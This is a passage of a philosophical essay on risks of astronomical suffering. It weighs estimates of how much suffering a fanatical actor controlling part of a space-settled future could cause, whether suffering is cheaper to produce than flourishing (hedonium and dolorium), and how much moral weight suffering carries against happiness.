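According to Thorstad, however, demographers are fairly confident that the world's population will peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion. Worldwide fertility has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and a population shrinks when the figure stays below about two. Thorstad cites Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would add at most about a quarter to the number who have already lived.

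Families with many children might gradually become a larger part of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad doubts this because fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. These are good reasons for doubt over the next few centuries, but over millions of years even a weak inherited preference for large families would have time to spread. Present trends are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone will eventually fill a galaxy.

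Thorstad also examines a more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. He points out that people who reach an empty planet have little reason to leave it soon. If they take a thousand years to fill each planet and then travel five light years to the next, expansion averages 0.5% of the speed of light. Under Ord's cube rule, which is only rough at such low speeds, settlers could reach about one in eight million of the affectable galaxies. In the starting case, the suffering of digital victims would still exceed that of arthropods, counted at full weight, by a factor of around 10^12, though the suffering of biological victims would not.

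The risk of extinction also lowers the estimates. Thorstad calculates that a 20% risk per century, close to what some longtermists believe we face now, reduces the expected number of lives in the Milky Way from 10^36 to 4 × 10^25. At 0.1% per century, the number is about 10^28. These figures assume that the risk never falls. A single disaster would be much less likely to destroy a civilisation spread over many stars, so the calculation is mostly relevant to whether expansion gets started. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) disagrees that Thorstad's corrections greatly weaken the case for preventing extinction.

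Thorstad's main objection is strong against estimates of how many biological people will live in space, but weaker against a fanatical actor with digital victims. The actor could copy as many victims as it liked, so their number wouldn't depend on whether parents wanted children. Thorstad himself makes a similar exception for digital populations designed to value expansion, which he says are far more likely than humans to approach the maximum.

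### Multiplying uncertain numbers

A single best guess for each factor can also hide how uncertain the product is. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) studied this problem in the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations the Milky Way contains. Many published estimates are so high that the absence of any visible civilisation seems mysterious.

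"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the mistake of multiplying single estimates with nine invented factors, whose product is the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^-44. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws, because some draws include several factors far below the midpoint.

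Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates, drawing each of the seven factors at random from values other researchers had published. The median result was 100 civilisations, but a few enormous results raised the average to 53 million. In 30% of the results, the number was below one.

The same method suits the suffering of a fanatical actor. Suppose, for illustration, that its share is 1% and that the other factors have these ranges:

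- between 10^16 and 10^22 reachable stars
- between 10^22 and 10^29 minds per star
- a suffering fraction between 10^-9 and 1
- pain between a hundredth of the reference level and a hundred times it
- a duration between one year and ten billion years.

With every factor at its lowest, the total is about 3 × 10^32 mind-seconds, which is above the first two values of H but below the one for arthropods at full weight. All five are unlikely to be that low together. If the factors vary independently and have bell-shaped distributions in orders of magnitude, the width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared widths:

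√(6² + 7² + 9² + 4² + 10²) ≈ 17 orders of magnitude.

If each range covers 90% of the probability for its factor, the product would have a 90% chance of lying between about 10^42 and 10^59 mind-seconds. Even the bottom of that range is ten million times the highest of the three values of H.

Ranges like these can't include zero, but some of the most plausible outcomes are zero or close to it. The actor may not want anyone to suffer for long, civilisation may never leave the solar system, and digital minds may feel nothing. Each of these possibilities needs its own probability, because a range for the suffering fraction that starts at 10^-9, for example, excludes an actor that only kills its enemies.

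The factors may not be independent either. Thorstad criticises a cost-effectiveness model of biological risks for estimating the number of catastrophes separately from the number of future lives, even though a future with more catastrophes would contain fewer lives. Similarly, a world in which fanatics become powerful may be more likely to destroy itself before it expands. Multiplying the actor's average share by the average number of settled stars would then overstate the suffering the actor is expected to cause.

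### Adding suffering across minds

All the totals so far assume that suffering adds up across minds. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek denied this for pain, on the grounds that nobody experiences the sum. If a thousand people each have a headache, nobody has a headache a thousand times as bad. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a technician is in agony under fallen equipment at a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most people think the station should rescue him however large the audience is. Thorstad mentions that the philosophers Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen have challenged longtermism by raising doubts about aggregation.

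Many philosophers who accept Scanlon's verdict take the middle position that harms add up only when they are similar enough in severity. The claim about fanatical actors holds more easily on this view. If no number of slight discomforts can outweigh torture, then the slight discomforts of 10^19 mites don't count in the comparison, and H consists mainly of the severe suffering of humans and larger animals.

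On Taurek's view, comparing totals makes no sense, but we can still compare individuals. No human has suffered for much more than a century. A digital mind kept in agony for a million years would be worse off than anyone in history. Running it might take only 20 watts, so a fanatic could do this with far less than a small share of the universe.

If two computers run exactly the same painful experience, some philosophers think there is only one experience, while Nick Bostrom has argued that there are two. On the first view, an actor that ran 10^44 identical copies of a digital mind would have only one victim. But the actor could avoid this by giving each copy a slightly different life, which would take few extra resources.

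### What could happen and what is likely

Writers on s-risks usually say that such suffering could happen, not that it is likely. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, for example, says that the number of future sentient beings "might be astronomical". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that if something goes wrong in a future with space colonisation, total suffering would increase by a huge factor.

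The claim about one percent is also conditional, because it assumes that expansion happens and that fanatics get a share. Given both, the calculation doesn't require digital minds to be conscious, because in the starting case the suffering of biological victims alone would be 25 times that of arthropods counted at full weight.

The actor's control also doesn't have to last forever. If the actor used a thousandth of one star's output on digital victims, it would match the highest value of H in about 210,000 years. With its full 1% share settled, it would need about a microsecond. Its followers would also have to keep the same aims while they spread, which is harder. Settling distant galaxies takes billions of years, and colonies that can hardly communicate could easily come to hold different beliefs.

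The actor must also want to cause suffering on a scale that grows with its resources, or accept suffering as a side effect of something else it wants. If the suffering fraction is zero, the total is zero no matter how many stars the actor controls or how good its computers are. If the actor controls this share of the universe, whether it would cause more suffering than has occurred so far therefore depends almost entirely on its motives, the factor for which the evidence is weakest.

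This suffering is less likely if we don't assume that a fanatical actor gets its share of the universe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisation spreads widely, a 5% chance that a fanatical actor then gets at least 1% of what it reaches, and a 10% chance that such an actor would inflict suffering on a growing number of victims. These illustrative numbers give a probability of 0.25%, or one in 400. If digital minds can suffer and the rest of the starting case holds, the expected suffering is still more than 10^31 times all the suffering in human history.

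## Whether suffering is cheaper to produce than flourishing

A fanatical actor with 1% of the affectable universe could cause more suffering than history contains, but the actors with the other 99% could create an enormous amount of flourishing. To compare the two, we need to know a, the amount of suffering that one unit of resources can produce divided by the amount of flourishing it can produce. If a is 10, the suffering a fanatic could produce with one star would equal the flourishing others could produce with ten.

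The ratio of resources needed to produce suffering and flourishing doesn't measure how much suffering matters morally. Two people can agree that a star would produce equal amounts of pain and pleasure, and still disagree about whether the pleasure makes up for the pain. Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* makes a similar distinction. A person's "N-ratio" is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Their "E-ratio" is how much good they expect the future to contain for each unit of bad. The resource ratio is one input to the E-ratio, and the other is how much of their resources people will choose to devote to suffering and to flourishing.

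### Hedonium and dolorium

The most cited argument that a is about 1 is in Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman points out that life on Earth produces very little pleasure or pain for the energy available, and that simulated minds could produce far more. Designers could then remove everything from such a mind that did not add to its pleasure or pain. Shulman calls hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium". According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Bostrom later used "hedonium" in *Superintelligence*.

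If a civilisation devoted even a modest part of its resources to hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) or dolorium (the equivalent for pain), the resulting pleasure or pain would far exceed everything that humans, animals and computers built for other purposes could feel. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain could therefore estimate the value of settling a galaxy from four numbers: the energy used for hedonium, the pleasure it produces per joule (H), the energy used for dolorium, and the pain it produces per joule (D). If flourishing consists only of pleasure, a unit of flourishing takes D/H times as much energy to produce as a unit of suffering.

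Shulman expects by default that H equals D. If a mind needs memory, some ability to reflect, and a connection between feelings and decisions to feel pain, it presumably needs the same things to feel pleasure. He concludes that the future looks good for people who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. They need only moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and "even quite weak benevolence" could bring that about, as could selfish people who wanted to turn themselves, or copies of themselves, into hedonium.

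### How evolution shaped pain and pleasure

Ordinary experience suggests that pain can be much stronger than pleasure. Shulman accepts that this may be true of humans and offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal that dies of an injury loses all the offspring it might still have had, while a single mating adds only a few. Pain and pleasure evolved to control behaviour, so it makes sense that animals feel the larger loss more strongly than the smaller gain. Someone designing hedonium would have no behaviour to control and could set pleasure to its maximum.

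Paul Christiano's *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020) gives a different evolutionary explanation. An animal whose brain wrongly makes a harmless plant taste disgusting will avoid the plant and lose very little. But an animal whose brain wrongly makes a useless activity feel wonderful will keep seeking out that activity, and may starve. Evolution therefore had to close off every easy route to pleasure that animals discovered, using defences such as boredom and a dislike of meaningless enjoyment. Animals don't look for easy routes to pain, so there was little selection pressure to close those. As a result, it is much easier to torture a human than to keep one blissfully happy.

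Christiano thinks people will probably overcome these defences, because the defences only had to be good enough to stop our ancestors. He considers it possible but unlikely that they reflect a limit on all minds. Some commenters doubted the model itself. In an environment with few disasters and rare but very large rewards, for example, an overly pessimistic animal would also do badly, because it would miss the rewards.

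If either explanation is right, suffering probably takes fewer resources to produce than flourishing in unmodified copies of human brains, because such copies, unlike minds designed from scratch, would inherit whatever evolution did to the originals.

In a comment on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern suggested that the asymmetry might affect designed minds too, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Pleasant mental states may likewise be rarer than painful ones, and take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that pain goes with damage in animals because evolution connected them, and that artificial minds need not copy the connection. Gwern answered that a mind might still care about the outside world and know the truth about it. Satisfying such a mind would require arranging the world well, which takes more resources than adjusting a feeling. This answer doesn't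 apply to hedonium, which doesn't need to know anything about the world, but it is a better argument about flourishing if flourishing requires more than pleasure.

In *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022), Magnus Vinding grants that avoiding the worst moments probably mattered more to our ancestors' reproduction than reaching the best ones. But he questions whether pleasure, as something good in itself, drew them towards food and mates. Cravings could have had the same effect, with animals acting to get rid of an unpleasant need. If so, human experience gives little reason to expect that designers could create intensely positive states.

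Vinding also argues that intense suffering could be useful again. If it helped animals compete, it might help future beings compete, and a designer who wanted the most motivated workers possible might give them the most intense suffering possible. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers whether "gradients of bliss" could motivate artificial minds instead, so that a worker who made a mistake would feel slightly less happy instead of feeling pain. Its author remains very confused about the question. The answer matters for minds that do work, but hedonium and dolorium do none, so it would not change H or D.

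### What a unit of pleasure would be

Saying that H equals D assumes that pleasure and pain come in units. Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what these units are. He compares the question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call the units of fear and pride "fearons" and "pridons", but we still wouldn't know what to count, so we couldn't say which emotion takes more energy.

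One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. Knutsson points out that a machine could be built to pass through a huge number of these steps without suffering especially badly, which some people would consider cheating. Shulman suggests using agents' choices or the number of neurons involved, but Knutsson does not see how existing data of either kind show that H equals D.

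Another problem arises if we call a pain and a pleasure equally intense whenever someone would accept the pain to get the pleasure. This measure of intensity already includes that person's view of how much suffering matters, so we can no longer separate the ratio of resources needed to produce each from their moral weight.

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen gives a partial answer in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. He argues that experiences vary along a single dimension with pleasure and pain at opposite ends, like hot and cold on the temperature scale. If he is right, we can rank all experiences from worst to best. We would still need to know where the neutral point is and how much energy it takes to reach each end.

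The value of a can depend heavily on where the neutral point lies. A dialogue in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* describes a simple program that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. If a reward of 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure of 0.2 and a reward of 0.3 is a pain of 0.2. The best and worst rewards are equally far from neutral, so if every reward takes the same energy to produce, a is 1. If 0.9 is neutral instead, the greatest pleasure is 0.1 and the greatest pain is 0.9, so a is 9, although the program and its energy use have not changed. For a program this simple, the neutral point is just a label the observer chooses. A mind with real feelings may have a true neutral point, but nobody knows how to find it in a mind unlike our own.

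Some philosophers put the neutral point at the top of the scale. Epicureans held that no pleasure is greater than the complete absence of pain, and Vinding finds it plausible that no experience is better than a wholly undisturbed state of mind. He mentions Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many states of extraordinary bliss but still denies that pleasure is positive. On this view, hedonium could never be better than neutral, so H would be zero and the cost ratio would be infinite.

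Other people describe bliss that doesn't sound like relief from a need they had a moment earlier. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote of "a happiness unthinkable in the normal state". Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, quotes him alongside patients who felt immense joy during seizures. The disagreement is hard to settle because people who have had similar experiences interpret them in opposite ways.

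Even with agreed units, H and D would measure efficiency and give little information about intensity. Knutsson notes that hardware that maximised total pleasure might produce a vast number of faint pleasures if that took less energy than a few strong ones. Pain could therefore be far more intense than pleasure even if H equalled D. This matters to anyone who thinks that mild experiences can't outweigh severe ones, however many there are, because they would deny that a star full of faint pleasures could balance a star full of agony.

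### Whether equality is a fair starting point

Shulman treats H = D as the default because he sees no reason to expect either to be larger. Vinding replies that Shulman says too little to defend this assumption. Philosophers' views range roughly from treating pleasure and suffering as symmetrical to treating suffering as much stronger, so anyone who gives some weight to each view should expect D/H to be above 1. This is a fair point, though the number of philosophers who have held a view is weak evidence about what engineers could build. The philosopher Travis Timmerman thinks that whether welfare is symmetrical around its neutral point is largely an empirical question, and says he would not be surprised if it turned out to be asymmetrical.

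Averaging over our uncertainty doesn't settle the question either. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 100 or one hundredth. Its average is about 50, which suggests that suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than flourishing. But the average of 1/*a*, the flourishing that resources can produce for each unit of suffering, is also about 50, which suggests the opposite. Averaging *a* treats the flourishing a star can produce as known and the suffering as uncertain, while averaging 1/*a* does the reverse. We would need an independent reason to hold one of them fixed, and there is no obvious one.

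Knutsson also points out that H and D cover only the energy needed to run the hardware. Building the hardware and writing its software might take fewer resources or less work for pain than for pleasure. The work of designing it is unlikely to matter much at this scale. A 1% share of the affectable universe could run about 10^44 minds, so even if designing hedonium took a million times as much work as designing dolorium, the extra work per copy would be negligible. A difference in manufacturing would matter more, because it would recur for every copy and again whenever the hardware wore out. Perfect hedonium could also be so difficult to design that nobody ever managed it, in which case its efficiency would be irrelevant.

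### Flourishing as a product of many factors

Most people want lives with freedom, friendship, knowledge and purpose as well as pleasure, so they would not regard a galaxy of hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) as flourishing. Philosophers who agree hold an objective list theory of well-being, on which several things are good for a person whether or not they feel pleasant. Hedonists think that only the quality of experience counts. Both can agree that agony is bad even if nothing else is wrong, so a richer idea of flourishing tends to increase the resources needed to produce flourishing but not those needed to produce suffering.

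In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. One score near zero would then bring the whole product close to zero, whereas if the factors were added, a high score on another could make up for it.

Suppose a life's value is the product of happiness, autonomy, knowledge, relationships and meaning, each scored from 0 to 1. With 0.9 for each, the value is

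0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If the score for relationships falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average of the five scores falls only from 0.9 to 0.74, but their product falls from 0.59 to 0.066.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also calculate what happens if each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Half of all futures score below 0.01, and three-quarters score below 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they call the best feasible one in this example, scores about 0.48, some fifteen times the average.

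This model helps explain why excellent futures might be rare, but it doesn't show that misery is common. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so the worst possible future in the model has zero value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person whose life is going very well apart from chronic pain. They say this person's well-being might be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives, which would still leave the person far better off than someone being tortured.

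A single failure can produce misery only if we assume that some failures are bad enough to make a life worse than nothing, as severe, unending pain plausibly is. If each of five conditions independently had a 10% chance of failing that badly, 41% of lives would be miserable and 59% would have none of these failures, so accidental misery would be fairly common. But an actor that sets out to create good lives can deliberately meet every condition, so the chance of meeting them by luck is weak evidence of how many resources a good life requires.

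When someone deliberately creates a good life, the resources needed for each condition add up, whereas the chances of meeting all the conditions by luck multiply. If a good life had five parts that each took as much energy as causing one person's suffering, a would be 5. The environment might take more. Suppose a simulated world with other people, places and things to discover used nine times as much power as the mind living in it, while a victim could suffer in an empty room. If the good life and the victim's pain were equally intense, a would be 10. Many minds could share one world, which would bring the ratio back towards 1. Variety could raise it again, since people who value diversity would see little point in a trillion identical happy lives, but might think a trillion identical lives in agony just as bad as a trillion different ones.

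The cost ratio also assumes that both sides use their resources as well as they can. If a society wastes most of its galaxies because it is mistaken about what makes life good, it achieves less flourishing, but the amount it could have achieved is the same. Including this waste in both the ratio and an estimate of what the society achieves would count it twice.

### What people report about their own pains and pleasures

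Psychologists have found that bad events usually affect people more than good ones, a pattern known as negativity bias. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) lists evidence for it from financial decisions, relationships and how people form impressions of others. The evidence about moral decisions is more mixed. In one economic game, participants were as keen to do good as to avoid doing harm. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* applies to animals the idea that pain influences well-being more than pleasure does.

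In a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, fourteen participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. When the researchers asked how much pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer was 800 minutes. In another version, the button would give a minute of pleasure to each of several people, and all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

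The answers show how much the participants objected to hurting one person for another's benefit. Taken at face value, the answer of 800 minutes would mean that a minute of pain counts as much as at least 800 minutes of pleasure. But the question says that the pleasure and the pain are similarly intense, so the answers can't show that pain is more intense or takes fewer resources to produce. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that Caviola and colleagues' own participants also gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness when told that the two were equally intense. Results of this kind are evidence about moral weight, not about the relative resources needed to produce suffering and happiness.

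Other researchers have tried to measure how widely intensity varies. Gómez-Emilsson argues that the familiar scale from 0 to 10 compresses the differences between strong experiences, as the Richter scale does for earthquakes. He cites, for example, the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who was stung by more than 80 species of ants, bees and wasps and rated the pain out of four. Schmidt said that each number was like ten of the one below, so ten honeybee stings equalled one harvester ant sting, and ten of those equalled one bullet ant sting. That would make a bullet ant sting a hundred times as bad as a honeybee sting. However, this is one man's judgement, and ten stings at once may not feel ten times as intense as one.

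Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, report a survey on the same question. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they recruited 110 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and removed 13 who were probably bots or had not answered seriously. The remaining 97 described their most and second most intense pains and pleasures, and said how many times worse or better the most intense one was than the second.

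After removing unclear and inconsistent answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had 77 responses each for pain and pleasure. The median ratio was two for both. If every step down the scale halved the intensity, six or seven steps would cover a factor of 100. Participants had also rated each experience from 0 to 10, and for 86% of pains and 88% of pleasures, the ratio they described was larger than the ratio of their two scores. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy take this as a sign that people give very different experiences similar scores near the top of the scale.

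They call their support for the hypothesis tentative, which seems right, because the sample was small, people remember old pains imperfectly, and the gaps between milder experiences may be smaller than the gap at the top. The survey also doesn't show whether pleasure or pain is stronger. The equal medians show that the ratio between the two strongest pleasures was about the same as the ratio between the two strongest pains, which would still be true if every pain were ten times as intense as the corresponding pleasure.

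Pleasure might also take more resources to sustain than pain if people got used to it faster. One study reviewed in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* found that people's reactions to pleasant pictures weakened with repetition while their reactions to unpleasant ones did not. The other studies in the review found no significant difference, perhaps because they were too small to detect one.

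All this evidence comes from human brains. It is relevant to digital copies of people, at least until somebody edits them, but much less relevant to designed minds, which need not get bored, adapt, or share our limits on pleasure.

### Which minds the two sides would create

How much more energy it takes to produce flourishing than suffering therefore depends partly on what sort of minds the fanatical actor and everyone else are willing to create. The table below uses invented values for illustration. A human-like mind produces 1 unit of flourishing per joule when living well and 10 units of suffering per joule when in agony. Hedonium produces 1,000 units of flourishing per joule, and dolorium produces 1,000 units of suffering per joule.

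| Suffering comes from | Flourishing comes from | Cost ratio (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolorium | Hedonium | 1 |
| Human-like minds in agony | Human-like minds living well | 10 |
| Dolorium | Human-like minds living well | 1,000 |
| Human-like minds in agony | Hedonium | 0.01 |

Shulman's symmetry applies only to the top row. A fanatic who wants to punish the guilty would probably need human-like victims who remember what they did, or at least understand why they are suffering. Dolorium would be useless to such a fanatic, because nobody could plausibly call it guilty. It would suit an actor that wants as much pain as possible for its own sake, or one that wants to threaten people who care about the total amount of suffering.

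However, few people would choose hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on an objective list theory, a future full of blissful "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value. If most people want human-like lives and most fanatics want human-like victims, the second row is the most realistic, and *a* is probably above 1. How far above is very uncertain, because the human evidence doesn't give a number and technology could change what human-like minds can feel.

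### More people want happiness than suffering

Most people want to be happy, and many want others to be happy too, but very few want suffering for its own sake. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Shulman's remark about weak benevolence relies on the same asymmetry.

People's preference for flourishing over suffering affects how much energy they spend on each, but not how much of each a unit of energy produces. Suppose people spend 1,000 units of energy on flourishing for every unit spent on suffering. If a unit of energy produces as much suffering as flourishing, the future contains 1,000 times as much flourishing as suffering. If it produces 100 times as much suffering as flourishing, the future contains only 10 times as much flourishing as suffering, even though everyone's intentions are the same.

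The amounts of suffering and flourishing may also rise together. Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, argued that people who badly want to create hedonium are the easiest for rivals to extort with threats to create dolorium. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure or pain, such threats would be pointless, and the future might contain little of either. The commenter also expected competition to limit both, because groups that spent their resources on reproduction and expansion would outgrow groups that spent them on bliss or torture.

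If many people work on producing happiness and hardly anyone works on producing pain, people may learn to produce happiness efficiently first. But research on happiness could also help a fanatic, because someone who understood exactly what makes a mind feel wonderful would probably know a good deal about how to make it feel terrible.

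## How much suffering counts against flourishing

Even people who agree about how much suffering and flourishing the future will contain can disagree about whether it will be good overall. The moral weight of suffering, w, is the number of units of flourishing needed to outweigh one unit of suffering of the same size. If F is the total flourishing and S the total suffering, the value of the future is

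F – wS.

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this weight a "normative exchange rate" and gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. If the happiness and unhappiness are equally intense, anyone whose w is below ten billion should call that future good overall, even though it would contain more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person alive today.

### Equal weight

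Classical utilitarians set w at 1, so a minute of pain and a minute of equally intense pleasure cancel out, whoever has them. This view is attractive mainly because it is impartial. If two experiences really are the same size, we need a reason to count one for more. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* quotes a related claim by MacAskill, that any good argument that it is bad to create a miserable life would also show that it is good to create a flourishing one. Vinding disagrees, because a miserable person has a problem that needs solving, while nobody suffers from the absence of a happy person who never existed.

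The hardest case for equal weight is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of lives in hell. According to Vinding, MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to the view he favours. Vinding thinks another case is worse, in which creating a hell would make a vast population of almost perfectly happy people perfectly happy. If a life in hell has a value of –1,000 and each happy person gains 0.001, then a million of these gains cancel out one life in hell, and any more than that make the exchange worthwhile.

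Vinding writes in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that he knows of no argument by Bentham, Mill or Sidgwick, the founders of utilitarianism, that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. But that conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who measures both on one scale and adds them up.

### Extra weight

Weak negative utilitarians think pleasure and pain both matter but pain matters more, so they set w above 1. This agrees with what most people say. In the survey by Caviola and colleagues, participants wanted, on average, at least three happy people for each unhappy one before they thought a population was better than none. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people how many generally happy people a new world would need if it also contained 10 people who generally suffered. The median answer was 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Vinding notes that people's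 preference for smaller unhappy populations grew stronger as the numbers rose, while their preference for larger happy ones grew weaker.

If the weight w on suffering is finite, enough happiness can still outweigh any atrocity. In the starting case, a fanatical actor with 1% of the affectable universe keeps about 10^41 digital minds in pain. With w = 1,000, equally intense happiness in 10^44 minds would outweigh this, and another 1% of the universe could support that many. Raising w to 10,000 only increases the number of happy minds required, so it won't satisfy someone who finds this unacceptable.

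High weights also look strange when applied to mild experiences. With w = 100, an hour of slight discomfort on a train would need a hundred hours of equally slight pleasure to make up for it, so many ordinary trips would be mistakes. A more plausible version would let w rise with the intensity of the suffering, from about 1 for discomfort to a much larger value for torture.

### Confusing moral weight with the cost ratio

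The 100-to-1 answer doesn't reliably isolate w, because the question didn't say that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. Some participants may have imagined terrible suffering and ordinary contentment. Their answers would then partly reflect that difference in intensity, which belongs in the cost ratio, a.

Shulman noticed a version of this problem in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, where he warned that some people build a moral weighting into their unit of pain or pleasure. He suggested distinguishing traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by how much hedonium they would trade for dolorium. Knutsson objected that two people could make different trades because they disagree about morality or about engineering, and that we couldn't tell which from the trades alone.

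Suppose Anna and Ben both demand ten stars of hedonium to make up for one star of dolorium. Anna thinks a star can produce as much pleasure as pain but gives pain ten times the weight, so a = 1 and w = 10. Ben gives them equal weight but thinks a star can produce ten times as much pain, so a = 10 and w = 1. We can infer only the product a × w from their trades, and it is 10 for both.

If we define intensity by the trades a person would accept, w is 1 by definition. Suppose Clara would accept a minute of a certain pain only in return for 100 minutes of a certain pleasure. Each minute of the pain then counts as 100 times as intense as a minute of the pleasure, and Clara gives equal amounts of pain and pleasure equal weight. Someone who demanded a million minutes would also count as a classical utilitarian. They would still disagree, but about a rather than w.

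This makes two mistakes easy. One is to count Clara's trades twice, by taking a = 100 from them and then multiplying by w = 100 from the same trades, which gives 10,000. The other is to take a = 1 from an argument about efficient hardware and w = 1 from the trade-based definition, which leaves out Clara's concern about suffering altogether. Knutsson prefers the standard philosophical approach of asking whether equal quantities of pleasure and pain matter equally. This keeps the two questions separate, but it requires agreed units for pleasure and pain, which don't yet exist.

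### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Lexical views rank outcomes by the amount of extreme suffering and use happiness only to break ties. In effect, w is infinite for extreme suffering. The philosopher Clark Wolf defends a related position, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes. He thinks pleasure is good in itself but is not the opposite of suffering in the sense needed to cancel it out.

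Many people seem to feel this way about their own lives. In a small survey of 99 people that Vinding cites, around 45% said they would not accept even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness.

There is also a more formal argument. In *The weight of suffering*, a paper that Rhys Southan's *Summary* explains for general readers, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers how two fairly ordinary judgements lead to a lexical conclusion:

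- Some populations live in such torment that no number of lives just below neutral would be worse.
- Any happy population, however large, would be outweighed by enough lives that are just below neutral.

The second judgement implies that, for any happy population, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. The first implies that the tormented population is at least as bad as those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy population too. This holds for any happy population, so no amount of happiness can make up for the torment. A classical utilitarian avoids this conclusion by rejecting the first judgement, but then has to accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than any given number of people being tortured.

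Lexical views have trouble with borderlines and with risk. If pain counts as extreme from 8 out of 10 upwards, one person suffering at 8 is worse than a trillion people suffering at 7.99, though no victim could tell the two levels apart. Nearly everything people do also carries some tiny chance of causing agony, so if every such chance counts, no amount of ordinary happiness could justify driving to a concert. Ignoring chances below some threshold doesn't solve this, because many negligible chances can add up to a large one.

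*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that drawing a line between extreme and other suffering exposes the view to "philosophical mugging". Anyone who could plausibly threaten to cause a single case of extreme suffering could demand all the ordinary goods in the world in return for not doing so, which is a serious weakness when dealing with fanatics.

A lexical view also seems to imply that an empty planet would be better than the present Earth, where some people are in agony. People who give suffering priority usually reject any attempt to act on this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, urges them to compromise with people who want humanity to spread into space, partly because both sides would gain from cooperating.

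### Whether vast happiness could justify an atrocity

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks whether any amount of happiness, or of anything else people consider good, could outweigh the extreme and unending suffering of trillions of beings. He calls this the Astronomical Atrocity Problem. He thinks it matters in practice because a very large civilisation would probably contain suffering on that scale, even if the victims were a small minority. The starting case would have 10^41 victims, about 29 orders of magnitude more than the trillions he considers.

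Defenders of symmetry reply that we are badly placed to compare extreme suffering with extreme pleasure. A commenter told Shulman that he would care more about dolorium than hedonium even if they were equally efficient. Shulman answered that nobody has felt pleasure as intense as hedonium might produce, and that someone who had felt both extremes would probably give suffering less weight relative to pleasure. This is a good reply to anyone who compares the worst human pains with the best human pleasures. But nobody has felt the worst pain a designed mind could feel either, so someone who had felt both extremes might raise their estimates of both.

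In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik discusses the same objection. His strongest reason for giving suffering priority is that extreme suffering seems horrible in a way no good thing can match. Unfamiliarity with great pleasure could distort that impression. But he also thinks it is wrong to force one person to suffer so that others can be happier. Discovering much greater pleasures wouldn't obviously change that judgement, because it is about who bears the suffering.

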